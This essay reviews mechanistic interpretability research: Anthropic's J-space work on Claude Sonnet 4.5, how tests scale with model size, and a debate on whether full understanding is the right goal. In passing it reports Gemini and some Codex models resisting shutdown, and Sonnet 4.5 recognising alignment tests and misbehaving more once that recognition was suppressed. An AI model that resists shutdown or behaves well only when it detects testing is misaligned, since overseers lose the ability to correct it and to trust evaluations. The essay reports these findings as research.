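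To test whether the direction for "spider" simply contains some of the direction for "8", the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the concept took effect earlier in the network, as one would expect if the model uses the concept to work out the answer.

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal vectors. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used another method to find the directions for intermediate concepts, then split each direction into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, although it held only about 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping the outside part worked in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed. The J-space would therefore look like most of the explanation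 if coverage were measured by its effect on these answers, even though it holds little of the variance.

Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step factual questions fell almost to zero, while the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

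This is unusually good evidence for a claim about a large commercial model, but the claim covers only a small part of the model's internal activity and explains little about how the remaining 90% produces grammatical text. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and they can't predict whether a new task will depend on it. The method only finds concepts that have a single-token name, and it picks up almost nothing in the first third of the layers, which may be a fault of the method. The broadest test was also less successful than the spider example. They took concepts such as countries and months and checked whether the same swap worked for different questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

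The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions.

### Larger models, later training and closed weights

The most demanding tests have used the smallest models. For each kind of test, the table lists the largest model used in the studies discussed here.

| Test | Largest model | Result |
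|---|---|---|
| List all the possible circuits | MLPs with a handful of neurons | Many perfect circuits |
| Keep one circuit and average out all other heads | GPT-2 small, on one task | 87% of normal performance |
| Replace an attention layer's output with an SAE's version | Gemma-2B, in one layer | 75% of the loss recovered |
| Give selected heads their outputs from another prompt | Gemma-2 9B, on five related tasks | Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0% |
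| Remove heads chosen from their weights | Llama-3.1 70B, on selected relations | Accuracy on copying fell from 97% to 68%, with no change for pronouns |
| Remove the most active J-space directions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two-step reasoning failed, but classification survived |

In the larger models, researchers have mostly shown that certain parts matter for a task, which is much easier than showing that an explanation is sufficient. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in which researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete even for that task.

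Training after pretraining also changes what needs explaining. Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with the finished assistant and found that both had a J-space, but with different contents. They told each model to copy a sentence while not thinking about some concept. In the assistant, "damn" and words related to failure each appeared among the top J-space words in more than 80% of trials, compared with 30% or less in the base model. GPT-2 small and Pythia never had this further training, so an account of either could not have included its effects.

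Modern models also do part of their work in text. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its steps on school mathematics problems, removing J-space directions did much less harm than when it had to answer directly. Presumably the written steps held what the model would otherwise have kept in its internal vectors. An explanation of how a model picks one token therefore covers only a small part of how it solves a problem over thousands of tokens. Nanda and colleagues add that sampling, long conversations and outside tools complicate the full algorithm.

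Outsiders can't run any of the tests in the table on closed models. When Gemini resisted being shut down during a task, Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction had priority. It always complied once the prompt made the priority clear. Other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. Nanda and colleagues could only guess why, because they had no access to those models' weights.

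### Is full understanding the right goal?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field should put far fewer resources into explaining models from the bottom up, though they don't ask researchers to stop. They compare a model to the weather or the brain, which consist of huge numbers of parts with many weak, non-linear connections. Meteorologists don't trace individual molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron.

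Their best argument is that a short explanation must leave things out. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. If a description a billion times shorter could capture the model's behaviour, the model would hardly need to be so large. A short explanation will tend to omit unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. Loss recovered has the same weakness, because rare failures barely change an average.

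This is a strong argument against explaining a model in one paragraph, but an explanation could also be long and well organised, so that people can look up the part they need. Gao says that many of his team's circuits are simple enough to understand fully in a day, and he hopes that patterns found in small models will recur in larger ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott propose studying and controlling representations spread over many neurons. The work on the J-space is somewhat similar, but it also covers how the model's weights read and write these representations.

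Hendrycks and Hiscott also claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Nanda and colleagues share their disappointment with progress towards full understanding, but think partial understanding has already been useful. Their main example is an Anthropic audit of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests. But the model was good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition, then subtracted it from the model's internal vectors. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Directions from SAEs, which researchers had spent years developing, worked no better.

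Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a concrete safety-related task, try simple methods first and judge their understanding by whether it helps with that task. They accept that this means giving up on complete reverse-engineering. They also concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do.

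Gao replies that a method nobody understands may stop working without warning. He compares it to fixing software by changing settings until the fault disappears. The Sonnet 4.5 audit illustrates his point. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction for recognising tests may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it might have caused the 8% instead of revealing it. They don't believe this happened, but understanding the direction more fully would settle whether it did.

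Gao thinks the main benefit of full understanding is that it lets researchers distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is hiding its aims. He also expects it to carry over better to future systems that work differently from today's. As evidence of progress, he compares the Mary-and-John circuit, which has two dozen heads and unexplained MLP layers, to circuits in sparse models that do similarly complex tasks with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (the individual numbers a head works with). He admits the comparison is imperfect because his team built the sparse models to be interpretable.

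One commenter on Gao's essay objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Looking up only the relevant part doesn't fully solve this, because one would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The commenter once hoped that good arguments short of proof would be enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and heads that suppress what other heads promote. Nanda and colleagues add that there is no sign of interpretable models becoming cheap enough to compete with the most advanced ones.

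Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible. He is betting that researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2 from an interpretable version of GPT-1, its small predecessor, even if his current methods never work on the largest models. To measure progress, Gao wants explanations to pass increasingly strict tests of faithfulness, while Nanda and colleagues want researchers to validate even the most ambitious work on practical tasks.
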